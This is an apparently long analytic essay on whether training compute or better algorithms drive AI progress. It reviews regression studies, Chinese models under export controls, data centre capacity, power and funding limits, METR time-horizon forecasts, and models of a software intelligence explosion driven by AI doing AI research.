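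Individual cases can't say how much credit algorithms deserve overall, so researchers have turned to regression, which fits one formula to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known size, training data and loss on standard collections of text. They started from the Chinchilla formula and let each parameter and each token become more valuable every year:

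L = A ÷ (N × e^(at))^α + B ÷ (D × e^(bt))^β

Here t is the number of years since a base date, and a and b are the yearly rates at which better methods make parameters and data more effective. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a fixed loss falls at the rate a + b. Most versions of the model leave out the floor E because the data did not give a reliable estimate of it.

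The best estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain each year. The 95% confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or about 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. At the central rate, the total gain from 2014 to 2023 would be about 22,000-fold, while physical compute grew about a million-fold.

Ho and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to estimate how much compute and algorithms each contributed to the fall in loss. The method adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one contributes when added. Compute accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement, depending on which models they compared, and algorithms accounted for 5% to 40%. Between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3, for example, larger models and more data accounted for about 93% of the improvement.

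They acknowledged the main weakness, which is that compute and algorithms improved over the same years, so their effects are hard to separate in the regression. The regression also can't distinguish better algorithms from better data. The 22,000-fold gain comes entirely from extending the yearly rate, and no pair of models in their collection shows a gain close to that size.

The Rosetta Stone study approached the same problem differently, using three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation has four models of different sizes, trained in nearly the same way, so comparing them shows how much compute improves performance when the method stays fixed. If frontier models improve by more than their added compute explains, the study attributes the rest to algorithms.

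By this method, the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At constant compute, capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year on the study's original scale, compared with 0.55 for the actual frontier, so algorithms would account for a little over half of the progress. But the estimate depends heavily on which Llama generation is used to measure how much compute raises capability. The first two generations give estimates of fivefold and fourfold a year, and Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. With statistical error included, the estimates range from no gain to fiftyfold a year.

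The two studies are compatible because their ranges overlap widely. The 2024 study predates reasoning models and measured loss on text, whereas the 2025 study included them and measured benchmark scores. Reinforcement learning can raise those scores a great deal while adding little to training compute, so it counts as a better algorithm in the 2025 study.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

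If algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient, removing the improvements one by one from a modern model should reverse that gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with small models. Most improvements were worth less than a factor of two each. Together, the tested changes made a small model 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying their separate gains would have given 21.7. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, the total stayed below 100.

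Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes that help more as compute grows. The first is the switch from LSTMs, an older network design, to transformers. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The second is the Chinchilla method of balancing model size and the amount of training text, which hardly matters for small models.

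Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 2023 levels of compute. At that level, the switch to transformers contributes a factor of 352, the better balance 3.7 and all other changes 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360 times. The first two changes, whose effects depend on compute, account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. A researcher limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP would have seen a gain of only about 20 times, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

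The extrapolation spans several orders of magnitude, starting from models with at most 29 million parameters, so a small error in the slope of the LSTM curve becomes a large error by the end. Nobody has checked the result by training an LSTM with the compute of a 2023 frontier model. The experiments also didn't include improvements in data or reinforcement learning. But the two changes still accounted for most of the gain when the difference between the slopes was 25% larger or smaller.

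This makes it difficult even in principle to divide the credit between compute and algorithms. Suppose a new method is worth 10 times as much compute in small runs and 1,000 times as much in large ones, and a company adopts it while increasing its compute a million times. The old method would need 10⁹ times the original compute to match the result. If the company increases compute first, the method contributes a factor of 1,000, or three of the nine orders of magnitude. If it changes the method first, the method contributes a factor of 10, and the other eight orders of magnitude go to compute. Both calculations are correct. Shapley values would average them and give the method two orders of magnitude, which is a reasonable compromise but doesn't measure anything that happened.

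The measured speed of algorithmic progress also depends on the algorithm used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that activate only some of their parameters for each token. The method stays the same and only the amount of compute changes. These models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two.

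So a company that found better algorithms but could not get more chips might gain much less than the historical rates suggest. It might also fail to recognise the best algorithms if their advantage is too small to notice in experiments that use little compute. This is better evidence that compute is necessary than that it contributes the most, because the extra chips would have been much less useful without the transformer.

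### A regression on 809 models

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) makes the strongest recent claim for compute. It analyzes how 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 scored on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Its regression explains each score by the model's training compute, release period and developer, and treats the unexplained part as specific to the model.

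A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to take a model from 50% to 69% correct. Over the whole period, progress shared by all developers had the same effect as using 7.5 times more compute. Developers differed by a factor of up to 61 in how efficiently they used compute, and models from the same developer often differed by a factor of 40.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They compare Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, with GPT-4.5, the best in their last. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or 2.5 in log-odds. They estimate that compute grew about 5,000-fold, which by itself predicts a rise of 2.9 in log-odds, more than the whole improvement.

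That result depends on how much compute GPT-4.5 used. Mertens and colleagues used a third-party estimate of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 7 to 32 times the compute implied by Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips and days of training. With the lower figures, compute grew by a factor of only about 160 to 720. At 0.79 per tenfold increase, that would explain 1.7 to 2.3 of the total improvement of 2.5, which is still most of it. But when Mertens and colleagues looked only at the larger models from major developers, a tenfold increase in compute added just 0.47. With that value, compute explains about 1.0 to 1.3 of the improvement, or roughly half. The lower value may itself result from overestimating compute, which would make large models look less efficient than they are. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the third-party estimates, compute was still the largest cause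 of frontier progress.

The choice of models matters at least as much. The study left out reasoning models because nobody had published the inference compute behind their scores. GPT-4.5 was the best model in its data, but o1 scored higher on the ECI. When ten reasoning models were added, compute still explained more than any other factor, but less than before. Because the main data end in March 2025 and omit reasoning models, they don't capture the change of method that allowed GPT-5 to beat GPT-4.5. Bengio and colleagues wrote a year later that improvements increasingly came from techniques applied after pretraining, though more compute for pretraining still helped.

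Below the frontier, better algorithms clearly contributed more than additional compute. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score fell fiftyfold in about two years. Some of this efficiency may come from the use of larger models. Microsoft, the most efficient of the large developers apart from Nvidia, trained its small Phi models partly on text that larger models had written. The regression includes only the compute used to train the small model, and Epoch AI asks whether the larger model's compute should count as well.

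### Chinese developers and export controls

Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. This created a rough natural experiment, because Chinese developers have had worse access to compute for reasons unrelated to their skill. If compute is decisive, they should have fallen behind.

They are behind, but not by much. The table takes Chinese models that set a national record on the ECI and finds the first US model with at least the same score, using data that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026:

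| Chinese model | Release | ECI | First US model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3, April 2025 | 7 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 6 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 5 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 months |

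These lags are approximate. The error range on Kimi K3's score alone is consistent with a lag of about three to seven months. Release dates can also be misleading, since a company may hold a model for months before releasing it.

Good figures for Chinese training compute are scarce. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1 implies that its base model, DeepSeek-V3, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain. According to leaked data that Transformer cites, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 older chips for 90 to 100 days, or roughly 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek therefore used about a ninth as much compute as OpenAI did 21 months earlier, and its model scored 7 points higher than GPT-4. Even without counting the higher score, efficiency improved more than threefold a year. With further training, a version of DeepSeek-V3 from March 2025 came within a point of GPT-4.5, whose training run was probably 40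 to 190 times as large.

A lag of four to seven months is also small in terms of compute. If effective compute at the frontier grows about tenfold a year, the lag corresponds to a two- to fourfold gap. Chinese developers whose disadvantage in physical compute is larger than that must have made up the rest in some other way.

Chinese developers can partly make up for having less compute through better engineering, which scarcity encourages, and through distillation. A developer that trains on a US model's answers gets some of the benefit of the compute behind that model, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing this in 2025. Chinese developers can also read published research and learn from their rivals' releases which approaches are worth trying. All of this makes it easier to follow than to lead, so the short lag is better evidence of how much compute it takes to catch up than of how much it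 takes to advance the frontier. No developer could use distillation to reach superintelligence first, because there would be no stronger model to copy.

Companies have also worked around the controls by renting chips abroad, stockpiling them and buying smuggled ones, and the rules have changed several times. China also makes its own AI chips, such as the Huawei Ascend chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia that appears in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The lag has not grown steadily under these conditions, which counts against the simplest view, that whoever has the most chips keeps pulling further ahead. But without yearly figures for each Chinese developer's compute, nobody can tell whether the lag stayed short despite a growing gap in compute or because the gap did not grow.

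### Causes that rose together

All these comparisons have trouble separating the effect of compute from the effect of better algorithms, and more data of the same kind would not solve this problem. Suppose every leading company quadrupled its training compute each year and gained 14 ECI points each year. The figures would fit equally well whether the extra compute accounted for all 14 points or for only 4, with better algorithms accounting for the other 10.

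Researchers can separate the effects of compute and better algorithms only by using models that depart from the trend, such as small models released late or large ones that disappointed. But those models also differ in other ways. Late small models often learned from larger ones, and the developers that could afford unusually large runs also had better data and more experienced staff. Companies may not release their failures, which would make compute look more dependable than it is. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that correcting for the link between compute and measured efficiency could cut the estimate of 22,000 by about a factor of ten.

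Funding also links compute to the other causes of progress, because an investor who pays for a data centre usually pays for researchers, training data and experiments at the same time. A regression on final training runs leaves out the compute used for those experiments.

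## How fast data centre capacity can keep growing

Developers have multiplied their training compute because companies kept building larger data centres. How much additional compute can help AI progress from AGI to superintelligence therefore depends partly on how long companies can keep building at the recent pace. This construction is fairly well documented, since a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to conceal.

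### The record up to late 2026

Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. It measures size in H100-equivalents, the total peak speed of a site's chips divided by the peak speed of one H100. Both speeds are for calculations with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers used in the earlier examples.

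In August 2024 the largest data centre site, owned by Google, had the equivalent of about 80,000 H100s. In late November 2026 the largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), with the equivalent of 1,475,000. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the largest site's capacity had doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. Errors in the estimates could put the true rate anywhere between about 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold. Extending the central trend to late November gives about 1.45 million, almost exactly Colossus 2's capacity.

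The record for electrical power at a single data centre has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Power has grown more slowly than computing capacity because newer chips do more calculations per watt. Colossus 2 can supply 1,246 megawatts (MW) to its computing equipment, not counting cooling.

Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that perhaps 16 million of them were running. Quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. If additions keep growing at that rate throughout 2026, the total sold will be a little over 50 million by the end of the year. Growth shows weak signs of slowing further, but buyers may only be waiting for Nvidia's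 next generation of chips.

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published its capacity over several years. Its capacity roughly tripled each year, from about 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in late 2023 to 0.6 GW twelve months later and 1.9 GW by the close of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the increase over those two years at roughly 17-fold, from about 103,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million. In May 2026, outside forecasters expected OpenAI to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year, and the company's internal forecast for 2027 was in the "low double-digit" gigawatts.

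### Why capacity is not training compute

If OpenAI had used every chip it had at the end of 2025 for a single three-month training run, at the 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip assumed earlier, it could have trained a model with about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is ten times the compute of the largest known training run, Grok 4's, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI didn't do this, because it needed most of the chips for other work.

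Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If final runs take a tenth of research compute, they use about 5% of the company's total.

Training compute can therefore grow faster than capacity for a while. A company that raised the share of its compute used for final training runs from 5% to 20% would quadruple the compute for those runs without new chips, which equals a year of growth at the recent rate. Raising the share again to 80% would give another factor of four but leave little for customers or experiments. Training compute can also grow more slowly than capacity, because a company whose customers pay well for inference may double its data centres to serve them and train its next model with no more compute than the last.

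Even a single site may have several uses. The chips that trained GPT-6 Astra in Abilene, Texas, were equivalent to at least 250,000 H100s, about half of what Epoch AI estimates the site had in May 2026.

The company that owns the chips may not be the one using them, either. SpaceXAI has rented all of its older site, Colossus 1, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. A company convinced that the most compute wins would be reluctant to rent so much of it to a competitor, though SpaceXAI may have needed the income. Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 and eleven months later released the model with the highest ECI score. Its compute had grown a lot in between, so this shows only that a moderate disadvantage in chips need not be decisive.

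### OpenAI's revenue and its compute

In January 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, made a stronger claim for compute. She wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that the company's ability to serve customers, as measured by revenue, "directly tracks available compute" (Friar, 2026). The table shows OpenAI's figures alongside Epoch AI's conversion into chips. Revenue is the annual rate at the end of each year.

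| End of year | Power | H100-equivalents | Revenue | Revenue per GW | Revenue per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | $2 billion | $10 billion | $19,400 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | $6 billion | $10 billion | $15,500 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | $20 billion or more | $10.5 billion | $11,500 |

OpenAI's revenue tracked its capacity very closely when capacity is measured in gigawatts, but much less closely when it is measured in computing power, because revenue per H100-equivalent fell by about 40% over the period. There are also only three data points, and almost any two quantities that grew quickly over those years would appear to move together.

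The claim is still plausible as a statement about demand, because a company with more customers than it can serve can sell more if it has extra chips. Friar wrote that OpenAI would have grown faster with more compute, which is probably true, although nobody can check it. Revenue growth may also drive compute growth, since she describes a cycle in which revenue pays for the next round of compute.

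None of this is evidence that compute makes models more intelligent, because OpenAI could have produced the same table by running one unchanged model for ten times as many paying users. Better models presumably attracted many of the actual users, but the table doesn't distinguish their effect from that of advertising, new products or habit.

Anthropic's revenue tracked its compute much less closely. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, as demand for coding and agents surged. Anthropic's largest site, in Indiana, grew by less than 50% that quarter.

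By July, Friar was putting less weight on size, writing in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that the objective "is not to build the most infrastructure" but to match capacity to credible demand. OpenAI had cut serving costs by 20% by using GPT-5.6 Sol to improve the software that serves its models. A company that gets more work from each chip can increase revenue without a matching increase in hardware.

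### Power, chips and money

In 2024 Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by then if a company were willing to pay for it, and that power would likely be the first limit.

Epoch AI's power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, which needed about 27 MW to train. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision numbers to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times the power of Llama 3.1, or roughly 6 GW.

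So far, companies have found power faster than this analysis required. It allowed for about 30 GW of AI data centres in the United States by 2030. In November 2026, the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracked, most of them American, already had 15.7 GW for computing equipment, and these sites hold only part of the world's AI chips. Companies have also found inventive ways to get electricity quickly. Epoch AI's site profile *Colossus 2* says that xAI installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it could get approval sooner there.

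No planned site is close to 6 GW. The largest in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Microsoft's in Wisconsin, which should reach about 2.3 GW in 2028. A 2030 run of the predicted size would therefore need a site much larger than any now under construction, or several sites working together.

The supply of AI chips depends on processor production, high-bandwidth memory (stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor very quickly), and the advanced packaging that joins memory and processor. In 2024 Epoch AI considered memory and packaging the tightest limits on supply, but still expected that 100 million H100-equivalents could be available for training by 2030, with a range from 20 million to 400 million.

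That looks achievable for the world, which may already have about 50 million for all uses. It is less certain that one company could get so many. Chips were scarce enough in early 2026 that the price of renting one rose by about 30%, but supply is responding. Broadcom, Google's partner in making its AI chips, doubled its shipments of computing capacity between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

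Money may become the hardest limit on growth. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. In June Epoch AI calculated that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle combined was about to exceed the cash from their operations, so further growth would depend increasingly on borrowing and outside investors. OpenAI was reportedly heading for a $17 billion loss in 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). But after studying Anthropic's finances in August, Epoch AI thought a lack of money was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

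The leading developers can grow faster than the industry only while other companies hold a large share of the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if the two started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could not grow faster than the world's production of chips.

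To keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, even allowing for cheaper chips. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, or nearly 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI has already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Superintelligence might do that, but companies would have to pay for the data centres needed to build it before they earned any income from it.

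### Longer lead times

Some expansions take a long time however much money a company has. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year to its lead time, the wait between planning a model and releasing it:

| Investment by one laboratory | What the laboratory must wait for | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
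| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | Half a year |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Longer lead times slow growth because investors are unlikely to increase spending a thousandfold in one step. They prefer to spend perhaps ten times more, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide on the next increase. When each round takes longer, the next decision comes later. OpenAI's stock of compute was worth more than $15 billion in 2025 and was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have reached $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch AI moved that date to about 2035 to account for longer lead times.

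Investors could avoid some of the delay by trusting benchmarks or early sales instead of waiting for full results. Builders can also work quickly, as xAI did when it completed the first stage of Colossus 1 in 122 days. A project of that size would normally take one to two years. Epoch AI accepted that the effect might be smaller than it estimated, but still expected it to slow growth.

Events since then have been mixed. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 budget, so spending sped up in the first year after the prediction. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana is also ahead of Epoch AI's earlier forecast. In 2025, Epoch AI expected the site to exceed 1.5 GW in late 2029 or 2030, but the latest projection is 1.6 GW in 2028.

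The largest data centres may already be growing more slowly. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected no data centre much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It projected that Hyperion would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, whereas continuing the trend since 2024 would give over 5 million. Construction delays are common, so the shortfall is more likely to grow than shrink.

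### Local opposition and the November 2026 elections

On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local measures about data centres in ten states. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that they supported restrictions or bans in all but one. In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, four communities banned data centres that use more than 25 MW and five banned all data centres. Voters were worried about electricity, water, noise and land. In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres.

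A limit of 25 MW is about a fiftieth of the capacity of Colossus 2, so it rules out any site useful for training a frontier model. Limits in a few towns have little effect by themselves, since a developer can build in the next county. State governments can do more. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that Texas elected a governor, Gina Hinojosa, who had called for a pause in construction until the legislature could pass restrictions. The new senator, James Talarico, wants to end the state's tax exemption for data centres, which is projected to cost $3.3 billion. Texas has 15 of the sites that Epoch AI tracks, more than any other state.

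Two days after the election, OpenAI promised to publish construction plans in advance, reduce its power use when the grid is under strain, and protect other electricity customers if a project is cancelled. It also repeated an earlier promise to pay for all the electricity and grid upgrades its data centres need, according to *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026). These promises address the complaint about electricity bills but not the one about land.

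Opposition will probably affect capacity more after 2028 than before, because builders have already started on most of the sites due by then. It may also push construction abroad. OpenAI's site in the United Arab Emirates could have 2 million H100-equivalents by 2028, more than any American site has today.

### How much growth is left by 2030

Small differences in the yearly rate matter a great deal over four years, from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030:

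| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Growth over four years | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | Recent training runs, and OpenAI's capacity in 2024 and 2025 | 256 times | 2.4 |
| 3.3 times | The largest single site since August 2024 | 119 times | 2.1 |
| 2.5 times | World additions of AI computing capacity since 2024 | 39 times | 1.6 |
| 2 times | A marked slowdown | 16 times | 1.2 |

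If the largest training runs now use about 10²⁷ FLOP, fourfold growth a year would bring them to about 2.6 × 10²⁹ in 2030, slightly above Epoch AI's 2024 forecast. Twofold growth a year would bring them to 1.6 × 10²⁸, less than a tenth of the forecast. The forecast is therefore roughly on course, but most of the growth it requires has yet to happen, and a company could still decide that such a run is not worth the money.

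Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, 256 times as much compute would remove about 63% of the loss that training can still remove, and 16 times as much would remove about 39%. Both figures assume there is enough good text, which is already running short. The 256-fold increase would also bring training runs closer to the latency wall.

Fourfold annual growth for the rest of the decade looks optimistic. It requires the leading developers to keep increasing either their share of the world's chips or the share of their own chips they use for training, and neither can go on for long. Growth of 2 to 3 times a year seems more likely by 2030, unless income from AI grows fast enough to pay for more. That would still be very fast compared with almost any other industry.

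### What a slowdown would do to long tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress in a unit that makes a slowdown easier to picture. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Researchers estimate how long a human expert takes to complete each task, mostly in software, then fit a curve that predicts an AI agent's chance of success from the task's length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length refers to the human's time, so an agent with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in five minutes.

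From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon of any model doubled about every seven months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, gives o1 a horizon of 39 minutes. Eight doublings from that level would bring the horizon to 166 hours, about a month of full-time work, and would take nearly five years at that pace.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly. In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

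Y = F(A × C)

Algorithms become more efficient only through experiments, which need compute. If a company uses a steady share of its chips for experiments, slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress. The time horizon then grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute.

If growth slowed from 4 times a year to 2 times a year, the logarithmic growth rate would halve, and the horizon would double every 14 months instead of every 7. Over four years, the horizon would grow about 11-fold instead of 116-fold.

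Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share a training method. On logarithmic axes, the horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line, flattening somewhat at the top. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute with the same method multiplied the horizon by about 2.8.

This gives another estimate of how much compute contributes by itself. If compute grows 4-fold a year, it alone would multiply the horizon by about 1.9 a year. The actual rate is about 3.3, so compute would account for a little over half of the growth in logarithmic terms. If algorithms account for the rest, they improved about 3.5-fold a year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.9-fold to 37-fold. Both figures are based on only two families of models, which is a small sample.

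Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, under which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows. They forecast that a one-month horizon at 50% reliability will arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend predicts. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

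These dates depend on the assumptions used. If human researchers also contribute to algorithms, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. If returns to compute diminish, as they may given the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data, a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

Because both trends were nearly straight lines from 2019 to 2025, the result depends heavily on the model's assumption that only compute for experiments limits algorithmic progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* is less pessimistic, predicting that companies will make up for part of a compute slowdown by investing more in algorithms. The model also excludes the possibility of AI researchers speeding up progress with a fixed stock of chips.

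Time horizons have since grown faster than strict proportionality to compute would allow. A 2026 forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, calculates from METR's revised data that they were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. That is roughly twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, so under the model compute would have to grow about 16-fold a year, but OpenAI's capacity only quadrupled. According to the post, the acceleration came largely from reinforcement learning (RL) and will probably fade once RL takes up a large share of compute. If so, growth in horizons may again track growth in compute.

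Time horizons also stop being a useful measure before superintelligence. METR noted in its original paper that an AGI would have an "infinite" horizon, because it could do tasks that take people any length of time. A system that outperforms 20,000 experts would have the same horizon, so a forecast of when AI will complete month-long tasks can't be extended into a date for ASI.

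## Whether AI doing AI research could replace more compute

The main alternative to the compute route is for AI systems to do AI research. If they became good enough at it, they might improve algorithms so quickly that new data centres would matter much less. A company could then go from AGI to superintelligence on the chips it already had, which would disprove the claim that more compute is necessary. The forecast that progress will slow after 2028 depends on the opposite assumption, that companies cannot improve algorithms without more chips for experiments.

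Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion, meaning AI progress that keeps accelerating without new chips or more human researchers. It is the strongest form of recursive self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement is most likely to start in software because a company can use a better model for research almost as soon as the model is ready, whereas better hardware depends on manufacturing and construction, which take longer.

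### A workforce that improves itself

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a feedback loop in which AI systems add to a laboratory's research workforce, and the larger workforce then produces better AI systems, which add to it again. The group, which includes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, wrote the paper to persuade governments to prepare for such a loop.

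The AI research workforce could be very large from the first day. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that a model with expert research skills would need no more compute to run than today's models, and that none of the compute is used to serve customers.

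More efficient software would enlarge this workforce without new hardware. If a better algorithm halved the compute needed to run each artificial researcher, the same hardware could run 40 million of them instead of 20 million.

### Ideas get harder to find

The main obstacle to the loop is that research gets harder as a field matures. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb documented this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). In fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, the same rate of progress took more and more researchers. They estimated that sustaining Moore's law now takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

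AI research has used up some easy, one-time gains too. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives the examples of removing duplicate pages from training text and correcting the balance between model size and data.

But an explosion could still happen even if new ideas get harder to find. While research effort on chips doubled about four times, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, so each doubling of effort produced nearly five doublings of output. This did not cause an explosion because better chips could not replace the people designing them, and the workforce grew only as fast as companies hired. In a software intelligence explosion, the research workforce would grow as the AI improved.

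Economists often describe the balance between these forces with a formula for how quickly software efficiency, A, improves:

rate of improvement = A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is research effort. The exponent λ sets how much a larger workforce speeds up progress, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. When effort grows steadily, each doubling multiplies efficiency by 2^r, where r = λ ÷ β.

If r is 1.4, doubling the research effort makes software 2.6 times as efficient. Once AI does all the research, the laboratory can then run 2.6 times as many artificial researchers. It needs only twice as many to keep up the pace, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, the number of researchers grows only 1.6-fold, so progress slows. Progress therefore accelerates only if r is greater than 1, meaning that each doubling of research effort more than doubles software efficiency.

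### What the estimates of r imply

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) assumed that AI systems can do every part of AI research. They compared how quickly software had improved in several domains with how quickly research effort had grown, and found that the ratio of the two, r, ranged from about 1 to 4. They concluded that AI systems improving AI software could overcome diminishing returns, even without more chips.

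Other estimates that Tadepalli collects are generally lower, with central values of 0.83 for chess programs, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1.

Chan and colleagues used such estimates to project how fast software would improve. Averaging three areas of AI research, they got a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. They assumed that software efficiency would at first double in 4.5 months, about the recent pace. Each doubling would then take 76% as long as the one before, so nine doublings would take about 17 months, and by then progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. Nine doublings multiply effective compute by 512, an increase that would take four and a half years if it came from physical compute growing fourfold a year.

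The λ of 1.40 is suspicious, however. It means that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although people working at the same time usually duplicate some of one another's work. Tadepalli does not allow λ to exceed 1. The table below sets it to exactly 1 and keeps the same first doubling:

| r | Where the value comes from | Time for the ninth doubling | Time for all nine |
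|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | Chess programs | 14 months | 6.4 years |
| 1.00 | The dividing line | 4.5 months | 3.4 years |
| 1.07 | Tadepalli's own estimate | 3.1 months | 2.8 years |
| 1.89 | Language models | 10 days | 1.3 years |

Even a loop that failed the condition could matter a great deal. At an r of 0.83, each doubling of software efficiency takes longer than the last, but efficiency still rises 512-fold in 6.4 years. Physical compute growing 2.5-fold a year would take slightly longer to increase by the same factor.

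In the last row, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about 16 months, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. Nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then, or whether it would be enough to reach superintelligence.

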